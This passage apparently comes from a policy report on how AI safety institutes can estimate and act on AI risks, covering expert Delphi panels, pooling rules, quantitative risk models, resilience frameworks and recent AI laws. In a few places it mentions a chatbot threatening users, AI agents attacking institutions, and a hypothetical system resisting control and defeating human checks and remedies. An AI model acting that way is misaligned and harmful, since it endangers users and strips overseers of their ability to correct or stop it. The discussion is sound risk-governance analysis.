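Public evidence of AI progress also lags behind what companies have built. By October 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models that were better than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* An institute that watched only released models could still be planning for steady progress months after it had begun to accelerate inside a company.

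## Estimating harms that have not yet happened

Even a correct forecast of what AI systems will be able to do would not show how much harm they would cause. No society has collapsed because of AI, so an institute cannot estimate that risk from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. It can instead ask experts for their judgement, combine estimates of smaller steps that are better understood, or rehearse a crisis. It can also study how well a society would cope, even without knowing what will go wrong.

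### How a Delphi study works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements. In one widely used form, the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group. Reading each other's reasons helps experts notice when they have understood a question differently.

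*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method to compare 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. The study was a project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. To join the panel, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The researchers recruited 272 people in 37 countries through invitations, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 (20 per cent) took part. Among the 211 panellists who gave a region, 79 per cent were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa.

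Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated AI's lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 10 points on "catastrophic" meant giving a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. They did this once assuming business as usual, and once assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

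Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or led to "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, but few people would consider it as bad as a lasting world dictatorship. Two experts could therefore both answer 10 per cent while imagining very different disasters. The scale also omits financial losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

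One panellist asked whether "harm" meant all the harm AI does or only the marginal risk, meaning the harm AI adds beyond what would happen with existing technologies. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that overestimates it in some groups of patients, who may then miss out on transplants. Without the formula, doctors might use an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get. Some experts may have estimated the marginal risk and others the total harm.

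Between rounds, panel members saw charts of everyone's answers, the anonymous reasons given for them, and AI-assisted summaries of those reasons. They could revise their September answers in October and again in November 2025. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds. The form already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

Answers can converge because people dislike being outliers, so agreement in the last round does not prove that anyone learned anything. The written reasons offer some protection, because if an expert moves from 5 to 15 per cent and names the argument that persuaded them, others can check that argument.

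### What the MIT panel concluded

Finally, Saeri and colleagues averaged the answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
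| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

For false information the interval starts below 10 per cent, so a different sample of similar experts might have left it out of the 18. The intervals do not show how much individual experts disagreed. Most expected roughly "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no history, such as centralised power.

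With mitigations, the chance stayed above 10 per cent for five risks: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. It was at least 5 per cent for all 24. Risks that started high fell the most, perhaps because experts thought them easier to reduce, or because high figures have further to fall. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague. One expert may have imagined a reporting rule and another a treaty, so a government could not use these results to choose between the two.

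The study's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has the headline "18 of 24 AI risk domains carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". This wording makes an average of opinions sound like a measured property of the risks. An institute that cites the figure should say whose judgement it is.

### A Delphi study that looks for disagreement

Governments may learn more from seeing where experts disagree than from an average of their views. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on AI governance in Europe, run in mid-2024. This variant of the Delphi method maps the range of opinion and the assumptions behind it, since a policy question may have no single correct answer. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part, with 22 in the first round, 19 in the second and only 12 in both. Newcomers could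 join in the second round, and nobody had to revise an earlier answer. This design suits a study that collects arguments, though it would be a serious flaw in a study of whether experts converge.

The panel rated each policy separately for desirability and likelihood. It considered greater citizen participation desirable, for example, but less likely to happen. An institute that asked only about desirability might recommend citizen panels without learning that the experts were less confident that the EU would set them up. Asking about both gives it a reason to investigate the obstacles. The experts also broadly agreed that enforcement will matter more than scope or technical detail in keeping European AI rules useful as the technology changes.

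The percentages need careful interpretation because the panel had only 22 members. In the first round, 12 of them (55 per cent) were especially concerned about concentrated power, and 4 (18 per cent) expected extreme risks to society within two decades. Only two members worked in industry. Both this panel and the one at MIT ranked concentrated power among the most serious dangers. Their agreement is modest support for studying it, since experts on both panels have probably read many of the same papers.

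### How the pooling rule changes the answer

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40 per cent. Their mean is 11.6 per cent and their median, the middle answer, is 5 per cent. Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds:

1. Convert each probability to odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it does not. For example, 10 per cent becomes 10/90, or 0.111.
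2. Multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which gives 0.0604.
3. Convert this back to a probability by dividing it by 1 plus itself. The answer is 5.7 per cent.

A government that had promised to act at 10 per cent would therefore act if its advisers used the mean, but not with either of the other rules. The table shows what happens when one expert changes their mind.

| Experts' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
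|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 40% | 11.6% | 5% | 5.7% |
| Highest rises from 40% to 80% | 19.6% | 5% | 8.0% |
| Lowest falls from 1% to 0.01% | 11.4% | 5% | 2.3% |

The mean of experts' estimates depends heavily on the highest one, while the geometric mean can depend heavily on a very low one and is zero if any expert answers zero. The median barely responds to extreme estimates, which is useful if the expert who gave one was careless but dangerous if that expert noticed something the others missed.

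The mean makes sense if one of the experts probably understands the danger and nobody knows which. A one-in-five chance that the most worried expert is right adds 8 percentage points to the pooled estimate by itself. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. If all five experts decide that a discovery doubles the odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds also double, which is not generally true of the mean.

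An institute should choose its rule for combining experts' answers before it sees them, and it should also publish the individual answers. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone can check how many of the 18 risks would still reach 10 per cent under another rule. The number would be lower if a few very worried experts had raised the averages.

### Whether 18 risks make a catastrophe likely

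Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote against combining the probabilities of separate risks into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they did not ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none did would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or 15 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent.

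The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that one catastrophe makes the others no more or less likely. If all 18 catastrophes always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only 10 per cent. The categories also overlap. An attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so adding the two would count it twice. The risks also share causes, such as weak regulation.

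A simple model shows how much a shared cause could matter. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that AI advances quickly while governments do little. In that case, each risk has a 34 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe; otherwise, each has a 2 per cent chance. Each risk still averages 10 per cent (0.25 × 34 + 0.75 × 2). At least one catastrophe is almost certain in the first case and has a 30 per cent chance in the second, so the overall chance of at least one is about 48 per cent.

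The chance of at least one catastrophe is then much lower than 85 per cent, but the chance of five or more rises from about 3 to about 20 per cent. That rise is more worrying, because several disasters at once could do more lasting damage than the same number spread over decades, as each would weaken the response to the others. An institute would therefore need to report both chances.

The experts may also have overestimated every risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for far worse catastrophes, including one with 800 million deaths. Forecasting platforms' estimates for more comparable events are within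 a factor of ten of the panel's, but this is a loose check because it could not distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk.

The next table combines both problems. The middle column uses the same one-in-four bad case, with the chances scaled down in proportion.

| True chance for each of the 18 risks | At least one, if independent | At least one, with a shared cause | At least one, if all happen together |
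|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 48% | 10% |
| 5% | 60% | 37% | 5% |
| 1% | 17% | 14% | 1% |

If the panel's figures are ten times too high, the shared cause makes little difference, so it would be more useful to find out how well calibrated the experts are. Asking about more risks would not help, because people who are too pessimistic about one kind of AI disaster are probably too pessimistic about the others, so their errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

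Waiting for catastrophes would be a slow and poor way to test forecasts of them. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a catastrophe within five years is equally likely to be 85 or 10 per cent. If the risk is constant over time, an 85 per cent chance over five years means about a 32 per cent chance in the first year. A year without a catastrophe should therefore raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to 59 per cent. An institute could learn faster by asking the same experts about smaller events, such as whether a cyberattack will close ten hospitals within a year. After enough questions, it could check whether events they called 10 per cent likely happened about one time in ten.

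### Building an estimate from steps

An expert who gives one probability for "catastrophe from cyberattacks" may have reached it through a long chain of reasoning that nobody else can see. A risk model breaks the estimate into steps that people can dispute individually. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes describing how the harm would happen, asking experts to estimate each quantity through a modified Delphi process, and combining their answers by computer. It also links the quantities to indicators that researchers can measure. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using AI benchmark scores as indicators. Its models estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do.

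Suppose criminals break into hospitals' computers and demand a ransom. The table uses invented figures.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Loss from each success | £10 million | £10 million |
| Expected loss each year | £20 million | £90 million |

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Without AI, the attackers have a 40 per cent chance of tricking a member of staff, then a 50 per cent chance of gaining an administrator's access, a 20 per cent chance of spreading before anyone notices, and a 50 per cent chance of destroying the backups. Multiplying these gives 2 per cent. If AI writes more convincing messages and raises the first figure to 60 per cent, the chance of success rises to 3 per cent.

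The marginal risk is £70 million a year. Each change is modest, but together they multiply the loss by 4.5. A test of how well AI writes deceptive messages would have detected only one of them, which alone would have raised the loss by half.

Nobody would know these quantities exactly. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value for each one from its plausible range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times to show how the results vary. If each of the four quantities could be up to three times too high or too low, the expected loss would probably be between £10 million and £810 million. This range assumes that the errors are unrelated, and it would be wider if experts who overestimate the number of attackers also overestimate their skill.

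Risk models borrow methods from industries that have had to estimate the risk of rare or unprecedented disasters. Nuclear engineers list the combinations of failures that could lead to a reactor accident, such as a burst pipe followed by the failure of a pump and its backup. They can measure how often pumps fail even if no reactor of that design has had a serious accident. Aviation regulators start from the worst outcome. They generally require manufacturers to show that a fault that would destroy an airliner would happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

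The nuclear industry has also learned that assuming failures are independent can be misleading. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators. People modelling AI risk could make the same mistake if they treated ten hospitals' defences as separate when all ten bought them from one supplier. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) discusses Bayesian networks, which can represent such links. In these networks, the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, so a break-in at the supplier would raise the chance of a break-in at every hospital.

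Some features of engineering risk assessment do not carry over to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from its service record, but many of the figures in an AI risk model come from expert judgement, so the model can repeat the experts' errors in more detail. Unlike pumps, criminals also respond to safety measures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that attackers constantly adapt to new defences, which can quickly make a model based on past attacks obsolete.

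Slow harms are even harder to model this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* is also meant to cover loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it has been tested most extensively on cyberattacks. Gradual disempowerment has no attackers to count and no moment when an attack succeeds. An institute could still model part of it. For example, it could estimate how likely a court that has replaced its clerks with AI would be to get through its cases if the system failed for a month.

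### What crisis exercises can reveal

A model contains only the steps its builders thought of. In a crisis exercise, officials act out their response to an imaginary emergency and may discover steps that nobody had written down. Suppose a health ministry rehearses the sudden failure of an AI system that dispatches ambulances. Officials might find that nobody knows who can order a return to manual dispatch, and that the police rely on the same supplier and plan to call in the same few engineers.

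In 2016 the British government simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. The exercise exposed weaknesses, including in social care, but officials could not have learned from it that a pandemic was less than four years away. Because it simulated influenza, it also did little to prepare them for the mass testing and lockdowns of COVID-19.

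An exercise cannot estimate how likely an emergency is, because the organisers decide that it will happen. A single run cannot show how likely the response is to fail, because different officials might make different decisions and people may behave differently when lives are really at stake. Organisers can also make any plan fail by adding enough misfortunes. Ministers who spend a day inside a vivid scenario may come to think it more probable, although they have learned nothing about its probability.

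Exercises can usefully measure how people respond to an outage. If the ministry timed how long dispatchers took to switch to paper and repeated the drill every year with different staff, it would learn whether the switch was getting slower. It could then use those times in a risk model to estimate the harm from an outage, but it would still need another way to estimate the chance of one.

### How well a country would cope

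Real failures test a country better than exercises do. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australia's banks, airlines, police and media, and cost more than A$1 billion. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) treats the outage as a rough guide to how exposed Australia could be to disruption from AI, because the country depends so much on foreign technology.

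Expert panels can suggest where to look for such weaknesses. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. It assigned most responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. But these ratings do not show whether a particular country's hospitals could manage for a week without their computers.

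Gandhi and colleagues propose a framework for measuring a country's societal resilience, its ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to AI-related shocks. They divide the indicators into three components. The table shows some of the indicators they collected for cyberattacks on Australia.

| Component | What it covers | Australian evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society easier to harm | 97.1% internet penetration; cyberattacks on 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees (OECD average 19.5%) |
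| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | A national response centre open at all hours; 1.8 million software developers on GitHub |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce or prepare for the risk over years | 70% of businesses report preventive measures; 15% of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 |

Vulnerability is defined more broadly here than in the climate guidance described earlier, which would count dependence on the internet as exposure. The indicators are also only approximate. Most people who use GitHub, a website for sharing code, are not security specialists, and a high rate of reported attacks may partly mean that Australian firms are good at noticing them.

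An international index puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required practices. Gandhi and colleagues did not combine their indicators into a score, and they say they could not tell whether Australia is resilient enough without an ideal level or comparable figures for other countries. A score would also need weights, and nobody knows how far more skilled programmers would offset poor security in a ministry. Their most useful findings are specific weaknesses, such as poor compliance in government and gaps in the security workforce.

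Researchers could test the indicators against real outages. If hospitals that scored well before an outage recovered no faster than the others, the indicators would be measuring the wrong things. Few countries have collected the necessary data, but outages are much more common than catastrophes, so the test would not take decades.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to look for measures for making a society more resilient. They argue that restricting what AI systems can do will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more systems lack safeguards, so society also needs measures that work even when a dangerous capability is widely available. They classify these measures by where each interrupts the path from use to harm. Some avoid a harmful use, some defend against it so that it does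 no initial damage, and some remedy the damage to keep it from spreading or lasting.

In the hospital example, police can avoid some attacks by arresting the criminals, and hospitals can defend themselves by fixing faults in their software. Hospitals can also remedy the effects of a successful attack by keeping paper records and agreeing in advance to send patients elsewhere. In the risk model, these measures reduce the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss from each success, respectively. Halving any one of these would reduce the expected loss from £90 million to £45 million a year, and halving all three would reduce it to about £11 million.

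In this model, the best choice depends on what each measure costs and how confident people are that it works. Remedies have an extra advantage when experts disagree about the danger. Paper records, for example, would also help after a faulty update, a flood or an unforeseen kind of attack. But some harms, such as deaths, have no remedy.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, identifying possible responses, carrying out the best ones and measuring whether they work. By that standard, a country could have excellent emergency supplies this year but still lack resilience if nobody had the job of checking whether next year's AI systems required different ones.

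### Why loss of control is hard to fit in

Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control to their framework but left it out because no existing definition let them assess a country's capacity to cope with it. Such an assessment is difficult partly because coping capacity includes the ability to recover, and loss of control by definition leaves no clear way to regain control. An institute could measure how well a country might prevent loss of control or stop it early, but it is unclear what recovery would mean.

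Location is another problem, because a country can improve its own hospitals and emergency services, but the AI systems it depends on may run in another country's data centres, where its officials cannot switch them off. Some indicators might also be misleading. The framework treats economic development as a sign of lower vulnerability, but richer countries tend to use AI more and might have handed over more of their decisions to it.

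The scheme of avoiding, defending and remedying works better where people gradually hand control to AI, which is one of the examples Bernardi and colleagues use. A government could avoid some of the danger by reserving certain decisions for people, defend against it by having officials check a sample of the AI's decisions, and prepare a remedy by keeping staff who could take the work back. But a system that actively resisted control might interfere with both the checks and the remedy. Separate layers of protection could all fail for the same reason, as Fukushima's generators did.

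An institute could begin by measuring how much control a country still has over its AI systems. It could ask how many hospitals operated for a day without AI in the past year, how long each ministry would need to disconnect its most important system, and whether a named official has the authority to order the disconnection. Poor results would show where to start, but good results would be weaker evidence because a system that goes offline easily during a planned drill might not do so in a real emergency.

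## Advising governments before the evidence is complete

Suppose an institute finds that a country's courts could not work if their AI system failed for a month, and its experts put the chance of such a failure between 2 and 30 per cent. The justice minister still has to decide whether to pay for a reserve of trained clerks. To advise her, the institute has to compare the expense and possible harm of each option, including waiting for better evidence.

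### How much proof a rule should need

Nearly everyone supports "evidence-based policy", but people disagree about what counts as evidence. Health ministries rely heavily on randomised trials, while economic ministries also accept forecasts and theory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the science of testing AI is too immature to meet medicine's standard of evidence. It would also count historical comparisons, simulations and reasoning from theory, because people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to guard against catastrophes.

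*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who wanted stronger evidence before governments act. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Seventeen researchers, some of whom later worked on the California report, wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Their caution addresses half of the evidence dilemma, the danger of entrenching a bad rule.

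Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and companies with a stake in regulation fund much of the research. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect dangers that companies don't want to publicise or that nobody knows how to measure.

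Casper and colleagues add that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". People can abuse the demand for proof in this way, but that does not make the demand wrong for AI. By 1965 researchers had good evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence for several AI risks is thin. Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had industry ties. The missing disclosure is a reason to read the article carefully, but it does not rebut the article's argument.

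"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" is most useful for distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Missing evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that would produce that evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend policies that generate evidence, so the two sides are closer than they appear in the debate.

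They could still disagree about how much such rules cost. Casper and colleagues consider the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Neither claim is a good measure of what a reporting rule would cost.

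### Marginal risk and its baseline

Evidence that criminals use AI doesn't show that AI has made crime worse. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to that from existing technologies. If someone can find lock-picking instructions with a search engine in a minute, a chatbot that gives the same instructions adds very little risk.

The California report uses marginal risk to decide what to examine. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, says that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. This test would be much harder to meet, because any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative.

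Marginal risk is a suitable measure for misuse because researchers can measure it directly with an uplift study, which compares people using a model with a group that might use a search engine instead. Researchers still have to keep the same baseline from year to year. If each new model were 10 per cent more useful to attackers than the last, every comparison with the previous model would look reassuring, but after ten such increases, the newest model would be about 2.6 times as useful to attackers as the original.

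Slow institutional change is harder to assess by comparing results with and without AI, because AI can alter the baseline. Suppose a court's clerks get through 1,000 cases a month, and AI raises this to 1,200, a benefit of 200 cases. Over the next ten years most of the clerks leave. The court still handles 1,200 cases with AI, but could now handle only 100 without it. A researcher who repeated the comparison would find a benefit of 1,100 cases a month. AI would look more valuable, but all of the increase would come from the court's lost ability to work without it.

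It would be fairer to compare a court that uses AI with one that had kept its clerks, but by then there might be no such courts left. An institute should record what courts can do without AI before they automate, or persuade a few to automate later than the rest. Bommasani and colleagues did not have to solve this problem in detail because they excluded AI's effects on work. But they list market concentration and single points of failure among the risks of AI, and a test designed to assess lock-picking instructions could easily understate both.

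### When waiting is worth it

In the two years after Newsom's veto, AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 he released recommendations that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown of dangerous AI systems. Someone who favours high standards of proof could say that he waited for evidence, got it, and acted before a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues could answer that the evidence consisted of attacks on real victims, and that the first attack might have been much worse. The two sides disagree partly about how likely serious harm is to occur before the evidence is available.

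A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the courts' dependence on AI is a real danger, and that if it is, it will eventually cost £1,000 million. A reserve of clerks costs £40 million and would avert 80 per cent of the loss. All costs below are in millions of pounds.

1. Doing nothing costs 10 per cent of 1,000, or 100 on average.
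2. Acting now costs 40 for certain, plus 10 per cent of the 200 that the clerks cannot avert. The total is 60.
3. Waiting for a decisive study costs nothing if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If it is real, the harm may arrive before the study ends and cost the full 1,000. Otherwise the government hires the clerks in time, at a total cost of 240.

If *p* is the chance that a real harm arrives first, waiting costs 0.1 × (1,000*p* + 240 × (1 − *p*)), or 24 + 76*p*. This is less than 60 if *p* is below about 47 per cent.

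The value of *p* depends on how long the study takes. If a real danger had a 20 per cent chance of striking in any year, *p* would be 36 per cent for a two-year study and 49 per cent for a three-year study. The government should therefore wait for the shorter study but not the longer one. Officials could also draft the necessary rules during the study to avoid a further delay afterwards.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

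| Case | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Waiting wins if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 60 | 24 + 76*p* | 47% |
| The study misses 20% of real dangers and gives a false alarm for 10% of imaginary ones | 60 | 42.8 + 60.8*p* | 28% |
| If the study finds no danger, the government can cancel the measure after spending 10 | 33 | 24 + 76*p* | 12% |
| The measure is hard to change and ends up costing 70 | 90 | 27 + 73*p* | 86% |
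| Nobody can repair the harm, so it costs 3,000 | 100 | 64 + 236*p* | 15% |

A government has less reason to wait for a study if the study will be imperfect. If it can easily repeal a measure, it can act now and still use the study's findings later, so waiting makes sense only if harm before the study is finished is very unlikely. If the measure is hard to repeal, the government has more reason to wait. People who worry about entrenched rules and people who worry about irreversible harm can therefore reach different conclusions from the same estimate of the danger.

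The calculation assumes that a decisive study is possible. No study lasting a few years could settle whether citizens are slowly losing influence over their government, so a government that waited for a decisive study would in effect be doing nothing, with a loss of 100.

It also needs a probability, which may be the hardest figure to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil*, as quoted by Casper and colleagues, that the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence cannot be meaningfully estimated, because there are no past data to calibrate it. An institute can avoid relying on one estimate by calculating the break-even probability. The clerks cost 40 and would save 800 if the danger were real, so hiring them is better than doing nothing if the probability of danger is above 5 per cent. The minister then has to judge only whether the probability is above or below that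 figure. In the earlier example of five experts, the mean estimate was 11.6 per cent and the median was exactly 5, so the choice between mean and median could decide whether to hire the clerks.

A sceptic could fairly object that the loss of 1,000 is also a guess, and that a large enough guess would justify any measure. The institute should therefore publish the break-even point for several sizes of loss. If the loss were 200, the clerks would save 160, and the danger would have to be at least 25 per cent likely to justify hiring them.

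### Steps a government can take back

An institute should look first for measures that a government can easily undo, because these make early action much more attractive. For example, a justice ministry might allow AI in sentencing in three courts for a year instead of banning it. A law can contain a sunset clause, which ends it on a fixed date unless parliament renews it. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing AI's effects on mental health in real-world trials, with a cautious, gradual rollout like that of a new medicine.

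A temporary measure can last too long. Keith describes a debate over a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double nine times before the states could act again.

Some steps meant to be reversible become permanent in practice. A pilot project may acquire staff and contractors who want it to continue, and a legislature may renew a law without reading the evaluation. The institute can reduce this danger by stating in advance what result would end the project. Lifting a restriction also may not help those it has already harmed. A small company that closed because it could not release its product for a year would not reopen when the rule lapsed.

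### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if a specific warning sign appears. It allows people who disagree about whether a danger will arise to agree on what to do if it does. For example, a government could promise to hire more court clerks if its courts fail a drill in working without AI. Someone who thinks the courts will always be able to manage without AI should not mind this promise, because they expect never to have to pay for the clerks.

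AI companies already use such commitments in their safety frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues describe how Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 the company applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, which is a much lower standard than proof. But a company that writes its own commitment can decide whether it has met the condition, and can change the commitment later.

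California's shutdown proposal would put a similar commitment into law. As UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes it, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of a model to order a shutdown. The order would take effect immediately, though a developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and cancel the order once the danger had passed. The proposal is not binding, and the state would need new legislation to use this power. A shutdown order would also be of no use against a model whose weights anyone could already have copied.

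For slower harms, the sign could be an early indicator. Suppose an alarm raised the probability of a real danger to the courts from 5 to about 30 per cent, as in the earlier example. Hiring the clerks would only just break even before the alarm, but afterwards it would cost an average of 100, compared with 300 for doing nothing.

Like an early indicator, an if-then commitment needs an exact measure and an alarm level chosen in advance. It should also set a date by which the government must respond. For example, a ministry could commit to funding 200 clerks within six months if more than four of the sixteen courts need over ten days to resume work in the annual drill. "If dependence becomes excessive, the ministry will consider action" is too vague because it doesn't define "excessive", set a deadline or require the ministry to act. If-then commitments work badly where the first sign might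 be the disaster itself, as with a sudden attack, so in those cases the government has to prepare without waiting for a warning.

### Laws that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures that would give governments more information about AI. They include registering powerful models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part as of February 2025. The American federal government had adopted only one in full, a national institute to study AI safety.

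Compulsory documentation matters because companies have a reason to avoid putting risks in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that engineers should not email their supervisors about a dangerous design, because an opposing lawyer could later show the email to a jury. If every developer has to record its risk assessments, a company can no longer gain an advantage in court by keeping no record.

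American states have since adopted several of these measures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating information for later policies. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and public bodies check the companies' claims. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

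The table gives the position at the beginning of December 2026.

| Law | Evidence it should produce | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Enacted |
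| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for the most powerful models, also risk evaluations and reports of serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |

Under EU law, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, fine its developer and, if necessary, require the developer to withdraw it from the market. The Commission can therefore use the same law to gather evidence and to act on it. In California, the recommendations Newsom released would shorten the reporting deadline to 48 hours and make independent audits compulsory, but both changes need legislation. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the state's recent laws on AI auditors regulate who may carry out an audit but don't require any company to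 have one.

Congress could still override parts of the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would preserve state laws stronger than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control the House from January, but the full text of the new version had not appeared by the end of November, so it was unclear which state rules would survive.

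The earlier calculation can also be used to value a law that produces evidence. Suppose a disclosure rule would shorten the study of the courts from three years to two. With a three-year study, the government's best choice is to act at once, at a cost of 60. With a two-year study, it can wait, at an average cost of about 51. The rule is therefore worth having if it costs less than about 9. If the study would still take three years, the rule would need some other benefit to be worth its cost.

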